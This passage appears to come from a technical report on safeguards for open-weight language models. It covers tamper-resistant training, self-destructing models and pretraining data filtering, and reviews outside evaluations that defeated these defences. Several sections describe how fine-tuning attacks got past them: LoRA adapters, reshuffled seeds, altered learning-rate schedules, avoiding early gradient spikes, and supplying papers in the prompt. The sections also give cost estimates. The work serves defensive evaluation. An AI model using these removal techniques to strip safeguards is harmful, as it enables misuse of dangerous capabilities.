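1. In the inner loop, the developer simulates an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the current weights on harmful material for 64 steps.
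2. In the outer loop, the developer measures how well the safeguard survived in the copy, then updates the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. The update also preserves performance on ordinary text.
3. The developer discards the copy and starts again with another simulated attack. For dangerous knowledge, this happens 750 times.

Let *a* be a simulated attack drawn at random from a chosen set, and a(θ) the weights it produces from θ. TAR looks for the weights θ that minimize

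λ₁ · E[ L_TR(a(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

E is the average over simulated attacks. L_TR is low when the safeguard has survived the attack, and L_retain is low when the unattacked model still works well on harmless text. L_retain adds the usual loss on that text to ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖², which penalizes activations for moving away from their values before the two loops began. The settings λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much general ability the developer trades for resistance to tampering. In one comparison, raising λ₁ from 1 to 4 cut average accuracy on dangerous biology after an attack from 39.9% to 35.2%, but also cut general ability from 62.5% to 54.7%.

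An exact gradient for the first term would have to trace how a small change in θ affects all 64 steps of the attack, which is too expensive for a large model. TAR instead writes a(θ) as θ + δ and treats δ, the total change made by the attack, as fixed. The outer update is then

θ ← θ − η [ λ₁ ∇L_TR(θ + δ) + λ₂ ∇L_retain(θ) ]

The gradient comes from the attacked copy, but the update applies to the original.

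The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. An earlier method simply tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. The model learned to make the loss explode in the first few simulated steps, after which it fell and the attack succeeded. For dangerous knowledge, TAR therefore maximizes the entropy of the attacked model's predictions:

−Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum covers every possible next token v. Entropy is highest when the model assigns every token the same probability, which amounts to guessing at random. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its maximum entropy is log 128,256, or about 11.8. For refusals, L_TR instead rewards the attacked copy for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

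### The resistance its inventors measured

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" applies TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tests the result against 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity. The attacks run for 500 steps by default. The table gives accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%. General ability is accuracy on MMLU questions outside the restricted subject.

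| Subject | Undefended model | RMU, average after attacks | TAR, average after attacks | TAR, worst attack | General ability, undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 68% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 38% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 36% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

On average, TAR resisted tampering far better than RMU. But a safety case depends on the worst result, and in biology the most successful attack on TAR recovered about 95% of the undefended model's accuracy above chance. The two most successful attacks both trained LoRA adapters, which takes little compute.

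TAR did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary one. Before any fine-tuning, TAR had made the model easier to jailbreak, with a success rate of 31.4% compared with 14.7% for the ordinary model.

During development, one kind of attack broke an early version of the biology safeguard. The researchers added a short form of that attack to the inner loop, and accuracy after the full attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. They take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses. The result also suggests that TAR is best at resisting attacks its developers thought of.

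*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* acknowledges that attackers can eventually get around such safeguards, and recommends them only as a supplement to other measures.

### Circuit breaking and self-destructing models

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes a defence that involves no simulated fine-tuning. Its main method, representation rerouting, changes the activations that the model produces during a harmful answer. If h₀ is the original model's activations and h the new model's, training reduces

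cos(h, h₀) = h·h₀ / (‖h‖ ‖h₀‖)

towards zero, the value for two directions at right angles. The model should then be unable to continue a harmful answer coherently, even if a prompt has tricked it into starting one.

In the TAR experiments, representation rerouting was the best of five safeguards against jailbreaks before fine-tuning and the worst afterward. Jailbreaks succeeded against it 1.4% of the time before fine-tuning and 84.8% of the time after. Good resistance to jailbreak prompts is therefore no evidence of tamper resistance.

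A self-destructing model is meant to become useless when someone fine-tunes it for a harmful purpose. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) introduced the idea and tested it by trying to stop a language model from learning to extract demographic information about people. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) developed SEAM, a version for larger models.

Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and g_b the gradient on harmless data. SEAM trains the model so that the two point in opposite directions. An attacker who takes a step of size η to learn the harmful data changes the loss on harmless data by approximately

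−η (g_a · g_b)

When the gradients oppose each other, g_a · g_b is negative, so each step towards harmful answers raises the loss on harmless data and damages the model's general ability. SEAM also uses a form of gradient ascent on harmful data, so that an attacker needs more steps and damages the model more.

Wang and colleagues report that their models, which had three to eight billion parameters, stayed mostly harmless after light attacks and collapsed under heavy ones. The approximation holds only for small steps, and the gradients change as the weights move, so they could become less opposed during a long attack. The collapse also depends on the attacker following the gradient of harmful data, so an attacker who removes refusals another way may never trigger it.

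### What changed when outsiders repeated the tests

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested that claim in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the biology model that TAR's inventors had released. They also tested RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations for harmful requests towards random noise. They mostly used the kinds of attack that each defence was said to resist, and found that apparently minor changes to the test could reverse the result.

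#### Random order

Fine-tuning software normally shuffles the training examples. Qi and colleagues used the original code to repeat three of the TAR paper's attacks, running each five times with the examples in different orders. The TAR paper reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third partly succeeded, reaching about 45% accuracy. In the repeat, the best run of each attack reached above 60%.

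An attacker can simply try again. If one run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each fine-tuning run independently has a 30% chance of removing the safeguard. At least one of five runs would then succeed 83% of the time. A developer who tried only once would fail 70% of the time, and could easily report that the safeguard is durable.

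TAR's developers traced the problem to software that had overridden their random seeds, the numbers that determine the order of the examples, so their tests had only repeated orders from training. After fixing this, they found that resistance varied at 1,000 steps but was consistent for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks. The published version of the paper therefore bases its main results on 500 steps.

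#### Software and training settings

Replacing the inventors' own training program with a widely used one made the attacks on both defences more reliable, as did a small change in how the size of the training steps varied over time. The second change required almost no extra computation, but with it the attack on TAR succeeded consistently.

Qi and colleagues found the weakness by studying why some of the original attacks failed. TAR caused very large gradients at the start of fine-tuning, which probably changed the weights so much that the model stopped working. An attack that avoided this early instability recovered most of the knowledge, so TAR may have made fine-tuning harder without removing the knowledge. The model also recovered much of its biology score after fine-tuning on material it was never meant to forget.

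#### The form of the question

The first TAR model scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions when researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D. When they asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. TAR's developers found that the data meant to preserve harmless abilities contained a good deal of the forbidden material. They trained a second model on cleaned data, and it did not have this weakness.

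#### Damage the first tests missed

The second model had other problems. It often answered harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with nonsense. Its MMLU score was about 55%, compared with 66% for the undefended model, but other tests showed far worse damage:

| Test | Undefended model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 24.9% |
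| Programming | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Compliance with harmful requests, first test | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Compliance with harmful requests, second test | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The last two rows show that the safeguard against dangerous biology knowledge had weakened the model's refusals of other harmful requests. A safety case that reported only WMDP and MMLU scores would have shown neither this nor the collapse in mathematics performance.

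RepNoise did no better. The original paper reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. When the fine-tuning data was shuffled, some runs made the model about as harmful as the undefended one. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. About 75% of the original test questions had also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model.

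### The case for narrow claims

Qi and colleagues do not conclude that tamper resistance is worthless. They compare it to the security rating of a safe. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood 15 minutes of attack by an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools. The rating doesn't mean that nobody can open the safe, but a buyer can judge whether 15 minutes is long enough for the guards to arrive.

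A developer can rate a model in the same way by specifying the tools, the budget and the result. Even a narrow claim can be useful. For instance, a safeguard that survives ordinary customers' fine-tuning would prevent many accidents even if a determined attacker could remove it. But the developer would have to state that the claim covers only accidents, and a reviewer should not accept it as evidence that the safeguard prevents deliberate misuse.

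Averaging results across attacks can make a safeguard that resists only a narrow range of them look broadly robust. In the version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 of 28 biology attacks were variations on one kind of fine-tuning with the same data, and only two used LoRA. Suppose a safeguard holds accuracy to 25% against the other 26 attacks but lets the two LoRA attacks reach 65%. The average is about 28%, which looks excellent. If the tester had run ten LoRA attacks and 18 others, the average would have been about 39%, even though the safeguard is the same and an attacker can reach 65% in both cases.

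### Claimed resistance and measured resistance

Other defences besides TAR and RepNoise have also done worse in outside tests than their inventors reported. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did in TamperBench.

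The comparison mixes two units, however. One step usually processes a batch of several examples, so

examples processed = steps × batch size

With 32 examples in a batch, 300 steps process 9,600 examples, so "ten thousand examples" and "several hundred steps" can describe about the same amount of fine-tuning. This difference in units may explain part of the apparent gap, but it can't explain TAR's original claim, which was in steps.

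Neither unit measures the time or money an attack takes. Qi and colleagues estimate that a 1,000-step attack on the eight-billion-parameter TAR model takes about 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. At an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a processor would finish in about 38 minutes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* likewise points out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Requiring ten times as many steps may therefore deter few attackers, unless they also need data that is scarce or hard to produce. Researchers don't yet know how much of an obstacle the data is.

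#### A newer method

TAR simulates a fresh attack for every update, so long simulated attacks are expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a cheaper alternative called PATCHER. It simulates a longer attack, stores the resulting change in the weights, δ, and reuses it for several updates. Each update reduces

α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

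where L is the loss on safe answers and α sets the balance between the attacked model and the original.

The main experiment used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and combined three sets of attack data with three tests of harmfulness. In all nine combinations, PATCHER had the lowest rate of harmful answers and TAR had the highest, worse even than ordinary safety training, though TAR's own developers might have tuned it better.

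The paper's summary highlights reductions of 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% compared with the next-best method, all from the attack data on which PATCHER did best. In one test, PATCHER cut the harmful rate from 56.0% to 18.2% on that data, but only from 76.1% to 71.4% on another set of attack data. An attacker would choose the data that works best against PATCHER. The method may well be an advance, but the only evidence so far comes from its inventors.

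### Tampering that involves no fine-tuning

Even a perfect defence against fine-tuning would leave other ways to change a model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that simple methods that involve no fine-tuning raised attack success on defended models from under 10% to between 16% and 96%.

The notation for the safety claim makes the problem clear. Let F(θ, b) be the models that an attacker can make by fine-tuning within budget b, and let A(θ, b) now include models made by any kind of tampering. Since F is only part of A,

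max { H(θ′) : θ′ ∈ F(θ, b) } ≤ max { H(θ′) : θ′ ∈ A(θ, b) }

The right-hand side is what matters for open weights, and a developer shows nothing about it by showing that the left-hand side is below the threshold. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant training against several other kinds of tampering, including pruning, merging and compression.

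*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tests three open-weight models, one with a self-destructive safeguard, and similarly concludes that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance. It recommends that developers test models against changes to prompts, internal representations and weights before release.

### Measuring the whole fine-tuning run

Most tests compare a model before and after an attack. This can hide a large difference between a safeguard that fails at step 50 and one that lasts until step 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore test the model every 100 steps. At step t they calculate

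R(t) = safety(t) × ability(t)

Safety is one minus accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, and ability is average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying them means that a model can't score well by being safe but useless. The overall score, the tamper resistance integral, is the area under the curve:

TRI = ∫ R(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

The published scores lie between 0 and 1, which corresponds to dividing this area by T, the length of the run.

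Suppose two models start with a safety of 0.75 and an ability of 0.6, so R is 0.45. When a model's safeguard fails, its safety drops to 0.35 and R to 0.21. Over a run of 500 steps, a model that fails at step 400 scores about 0.40, and one that fails at step 50 scores about 0.23. If tested only at the end of the run, both would score 0.21.

Dahlgren and Muhamed compared 11 models. A small Microsoft model with no special defence scored highest, at 0.358. The best defended version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1 8B. It used latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations during training. Representation rerouting scored 0.297. TAR came last, at 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917, but its average ability was only 0.144.

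The small differences mean little, because each test used only 100 questions and the undefended comparison was a slightly newer model. TAR's low position is more informative, but it raises the question of whether a score should penalize a model for losing its abilities after an attack, as TamperTest does. The TAR paper argues that this loss is acceptable because preserving the abilities is up to the attacker. That is reasonable for misuse, since a model that produces nonsense when someone tries to make it dangerous is self-destructing as intended. But the loss would still harm an honest user whose data contains some of the forbidden material, and Qi and colleagues showed that an attacker may be able to avoid it.

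The integral also averages over time, but an attacker needs the model to be dangerous at only one point. In the invented example, anyone who can run 500 steps gets an equally dangerous model in both cases. TamperTest is a good way to compare defences, but a safety case needs the whole curve, so that a reviewer can find the first point within the attacker's budget where the model is both knowledgeable and capable.

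### What to demand of a resistance claim

Qi and colleagues provide a checklist for testing durable safeguards. Together with the later results, it suggests that a reviewer should ask for the following before accepting a claim of tamper resistance:

- Results from outside testers who have the weights, the training details and enough time. The inventors' own tests of TAR and RepNoise were too favorable even though both teams had tried many attacks or settings.
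- Several runs of each attack with different random seeds, a broad search over training settings, and widely used software. The developer should report the worst result as well as the average, and make sure that test questions don't appear in the training data.
- Adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed by someone who has studied how this particular defence works. A standard set of attacks would probably have missed the early instability on which TAR seems to have relied.
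- Tests of every kind of tampering that the claim covers. If the developer tested only fine-tuning, the claim should mention only fine-tuning, and an argument for releasing the weights then needs other evidence for the rest.
- The cost of the cheapest successful attack in money, hours, skill and data, along with the number of steps and the batch size. If no attack succeeded, the developer should state how much the testers spent.
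- A broad check for side effects, including mathematics, programming, harmless questions close to the forbidden subject, and refusals of unrelated harmful requests. The developer should also fine-tune the model for an ordinary purpose and check that it still learns, since customers choose open weights partly for that reason.

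## Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Safeguards added to a finished model keep failing because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining, so the model never learns it. Fine-tuning then has no hidden knowledge to uncover, but it can still teach the model the subject. Developers who rely on filtering in a safety case therefore have to show how hard it would be to do so.

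### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats, then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. Their filter has two stages:

1. A blocklist catches every document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on biothreat-related subjects. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this check.
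2. A classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, reads what the blocklist has caught and decides which documents to remove.

The blocklist takes little computing but is imprecise, with terms as broad as "bioinformatics". In one test it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it caught were relevant. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. Their strong filter used the blocklist alone and removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final stage that contained more scientific text. Their weak filter was the same in the main stage but added the classifier in the final stage, where it removed only 4.96%. Even running both the blocklist and the classifier on all the data would have added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

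Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. To reach that total, the filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered model. They also took copies of it and applied circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's activations on the forbidden subject.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues first had to fix the WMDP biology test, on which always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. Three other language models all answered the same 405 questions correctly when shown only the answer options, so the researchers dropped those questions and kept the other 868. In a second test, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the other options, and counted the most probable answer as its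 choice.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model.

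The biology results depend on the test. With each answer scored separately, both filtered models were close to chance. On multiple choice, the weak filter left

(34.0 − 25) / (43.0 − 25) = 50%

of the unfiltered model's accuracy above chance. Some of this may come from shortcuts that the repair missed, and some from biology that the model picked up in permitted documents. Either way, "the model never learned it" overstates what this filter achieved.

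Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple choice and slightly worse on the second test. A developer who tested only the unmodified models would have had little reason to prefer filtering.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the filtered-out subject. They used 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps, updating all the weights in two runs and training LoRA adapters in two others. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

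*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result both as resistance "up to 10,000 steps" and as the amount of fine-tuning it takes to recover the lost performance. The first description doesn't mean that the scores did not change during those steps. For a safety case, 10,000 steps is therefore better understood as the effort needed to recover the performance than as a barrier to recovering it.

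The results were clearer for harmless fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text. The filtered models' biology scores did not improve, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This is good evidence that filtering withstands harmless fine-tuning, which can accidentally undo refusals and unlearning.

Filtering and circuit breaking also worked well together. Attacks on the internal activations had been surprisingly effective against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, and adding circuit breaking made them less effective. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the model false beliefs by adding documents with deliberate errors about biothreats to the training data. This failed and often raised the biology scores, perhaps because the documents made the model more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

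### What the fine-tuning costs

Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot, but it takes little computing. The following is an estimate made here, not a figure from *Deep Ignorance*. A common rule puts the arithmetic needed for training at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹ parameters) × (3 × 10⁸ tokens) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

The 300 million tokens equal about 0.05% of the 550 billion in the training set. Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI, can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, one H100 would finish training on the 300 million tokens in roughly nine hours. This training takes about fourteen times as much computing as the 1,000-step attack on TAR described earlier, but someone could still run it overnight on a single rented processor.

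O'Brien and colleagues' own records support this estimate. They report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, which are similar processors. Maiwald and colleagues read this as the total for all four runs, and estimate that one run that changes all the weights takes about ten processor-hours, or $50. If the 17 hours were for a single run, that run would have cost about $170 at the same hourly price. Both amounts are well within the $1,000 available to the data analyst in the cyber safety case.

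O'Brien and colleagues agree that extra steps cost an attacker very little, and think the real obstacle may be getting good data. They note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and on that basis suggest that collecting suitable material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. Dangerous material might be even harder to collect than WMDP's relatively harmless stand-ins.

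That argument is plausible but untested. Part of the $200,000 went to writing questions, which an attacker doesn't need. Nobody has measured how much less effective an attack becomes with smaller or less carefully chosen data, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a different attack might work better than theirs. Only one person may have to pay, too, because anyone can then copy the dataset or the fine-tuned model. A safety case should therefore state the cost of data separately from the cost of computing, and explain why the likely attacker couldn't get the data more cheaply.

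### Why other studies report different numbers

Later experiments confirm that filtering works, but their estimates of how much fine-tuning it withstands differ greatly. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology articles from Wikipedia before training a small model on it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from a collection of educational web pages, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Both teams then measured how many tokens of fine-tuning on the missing subject the filtered model needed to match an unfiltered one.

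| Study | Parameters | What had to match the unfiltered model | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Scores on biology questions | Up to 305 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Loss on Wikipedia biology articles | 85–92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Loss on medical papers | 0.1 million |

The largest figure is about 3,000 times the smallest. The studies differ in model size, subject and training data, but the choice of measurement probably also matters a lot. A model can lower its loss on medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, long before it has learned enough medicine to answer questions. A developer therefore can't assume that a result such as "filtering withstands 300 million tokens" holds for a different model or test.

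Glarou and Jaggi also tried to improve on filtering. Every 50 steps during pretraining, they performed one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which made medical text less probable. For the largest model, this raised the fine-tuning needed from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens. By the six-operations rule, that lengthens the attack on one H100 from about two seconds to only about half a minute. However, even after much longer fine-tuning, the model remained worse at medical questions than the model with filtering alone, so the loss measure may understate the benefit.

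#### Removing words instead of documents

A harmless document may contain a few dangerous sentences, and a filter that removes whole documents must either keep those sentences or lose the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoided this choice by hiding individual tokens. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about 1/30 of the compute.

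The advantage was much smaller under fine-tuning. Restoring medical performance took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, the unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many after document removal. The figure for document removal is far below the more than tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, which is another reason to test each model separately.

#### Larger models

Rathi and Radford found that filtering left larger models further behind their unfiltered equivalents, but that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining, to catch up. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend in protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. That share rose with model size, although every model had trained on the same number of tokens.

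The protein models also show that filtering can be undone cheaply when the missing data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. Predictions about viral proteins got worse, while predictions about other proteins hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80. The sequences came from a public database, so an attacker would not have to pay experts to write or select them.

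These models are all much smaller than the leading open-weight models. If a model a hundred times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* needed the same 305 million tokens, an attack would cost about $5,000. The larger model might need fewer tokens, because larger models tend to learn more from each example.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered model. An attacker could supply information in the same way, using a collection of papers or a search tool, without changing any weights.

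Filtering doesn't stop a model from using an answer given in its prompt, but circuit breaking made models fail on these questions even then. When the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts, however, every defence they tested failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together. Anyone who downloads a model can both fine-tune it and put the abstracts in its prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model may add little if a person can find and read the same information directly. This is reasonable for a simple fact, but less convincing when a novice needs help understanding several technical papers and fitting them together. More capable models are better at giving that help. Kyle O'Brien, one of the study's two lead authors, has since warned that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail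 as models improve.

This weakness can be useful for a model behind an API, because the provider could give trusted researchers a database of the missing material and withhold it from everyone else.

### Facts, habits and skills

Filtering seems to work best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works badly on tendencies, such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests, because these require no specialist knowledge. They tested this on small models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, and it was more vulnerable to prompts that included examples of harmful answers.

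A developer who filters training data still needs refusal training, and the type of filter may affect how well that refusal training works. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions and answer others. After token removal, the model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. After document removal, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

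General skills are harder to filter out. Someone who attacks computer systems needs to read code, find errors and write programs, and a developer wants a commercial model to do all of these well. Most of that ability would remain if the developer removed articles about hacking, and removing enough code to prevent it would ruin the model for ordinary programmers. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. A developer might reasonably use filtering to support a safety claim about specialized virology, but the same argument would be weak for cyberattacks.

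Even when the filtered subject is factual, filtering also weakens the model in neighboring fields. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medicine, the largest model's loss rose by 0.44 on biology questions, compared with 0.03 on general questions. An average over general tests can hide this, so a developer who filters biothreat material should also report results for ordinary biology.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

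Filtering depends on finding the dangerous documents, and at the scale of a pretraining dataset some will slip through. Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking to reduce the harm from these mistakes. They reserve a small part of the network for the dangerous subject and divide its weights into θ_f, the reserved part, and θ_r, the rest. On documents labeled as dangerous, training updates only the reserved part:

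θ_f ← θ_f − η∇L,  θ_r unchanged

During training, the developer switches off the reserved part on some documents labeled safe, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets the reserved part's parameters, θ_f, to zero, which should delete the knowledge stored in them.

The method can tolerate missed labels because unlabeled documents mostly update the part of the model that already handles their subject. In a test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove a model's Spanish ability but left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. The finished model was about as good at Spanish as one trained normally on fewer than 1 million Spanish tokens.

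In the Wikipedia experiment, undoing the removal took 92 million tokens, the same as for the stricter of two filters. Undoing RMU took 13 million. The removal method needed about 5% more computing to reach the same general performance.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends this idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds separate small modules to each layer for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialized kind of code. Switching modules on or off gives 16 versions of the model from one training run, so a provider could offer the virology module only to a vetted laboratory. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the training data, and it worked better when half the labels were missing.

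GRAM provides limited support for a safety case. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted knowledge with only about 0.5 million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than *Deep Ignorance* used, and they expect a larger attack to recover some of it. They also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could carry out dangerous tasks. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, but the researchers note that larger filtered models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. Because a threshold for harm is absolute, a larger filtered model could cross it despite being further behind its unfiltered equivalent.

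These methods also leave the developer with a complete model that contains the dangerous modules. Even if the developer releases only the version without them, it still has to protect the complete model from theft. Ordinary filtering doesn't require the developer to create such a model.

Both methods shape the model from the start of pretraining, so the developer must plan ahead. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move dangerous knowledge after pretraining in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Further training puts the dangerous knowledge into designated subnetworks that the developer can delete, and is meant to remove it from the others. Because those other subnetworks once held the knowledge, a reviewer should ask for the same relearning tests as for any unlearning method.

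### What developers have reported

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Anthropic's own pretraining data, then trained models from scratch. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The paper reports this as a 33% reduction in accuracy above chance, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

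This is a modest effect on a model that already knew little of the subject. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would reverse it. They also found that a classifier's accuracy did not reliably predict its usefulness. The one that scored best on artificial test documents did not help when they added it to the filter for real pretraining data, and the combination slightly raised the model's score on dangerous questions. A developer therefore has to test the trained model, since an accurate classifier doesn't establish that the model lacks the knowledge. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model.

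OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, from the pretraining data for its gpt-oss models, according to company documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). For biological models, Maiwald and colleagues report that Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals and plants), and that ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues add that other researchers have already improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes.

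O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none explained precisely what they had removed, how much, by what method, or how they had checked the result. Without these details, a reviewer can't tell whether a filter resembles the one in *Deep Ignorance* or removed only a few obvious documents. Publishing the full blocklist might help attackers, but a developer could still report the share of documents removed, test scores with and without filtering, and the smallest amount of fine-tuning that restored the knowledge.

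## Measuring what the model can do without its safeguards

A developer who relies on refusals, unlearning or tamper-resistant training has to show how much fine-tuning the safeguard survives. The developer doesn't need to show this if they can instead make an inability argument, which shows that the model couldn't help anyone cause serious harm even without its safeguards. Goemans and colleagues used this kind of argument for cyberattacks.

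The evidence for this claim is a measurement of worst-case capability, which is what the model can do after a capable adversary has removed its safeguards and trained it for a harmful task.

### The procedure

The testers do what the adversary would do, then compare the result with a limit and with what people can already get elsewhere:

1. Remove the model's refusals, so that a low score reflects a lack of ability and not unwillingness.
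2. Train the model further in the harmful domain.
3. Give it tools, such as a web browser or a terminal, and allow it several attempts at each task.
4. Compare its best scores with a threshold chosen in advance, such as the scores of human experts.
5. Compare them with the scores of other available models.

Let W(θ) be the harm that someone could do with the most dangerous model in A(θ, b). Let B be the most harm that the same person could do with models and tools that are already available. The developer can then make two separate claims:

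absolute risk: W(θ) < T

marginal risk: W(θ) − B < ε

T is the harm threshold, as before, and ε is a small increase that the developer considers tolerable. A model can pass one test and fail the other. The most capable open-weight model yet might still be well below T, and a model far above T adds little risk if equally dangerous models are already available.

Test scores give only a lower bound on W(θ), so a low score supports an inability claim only to the extent that the testers tried as hard as the attacker would.

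### How much refusals hide

Dombrowski and colleagues built their Safety Gap Toolkit to automate removing a model's refusals and comparing the model before and after. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, actionable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this capability between the released model and the same model without its safeguards.

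Measuring the capability directly would take a set of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers. The researchers know of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They therefore multiply two simpler measurements:

E = c × k

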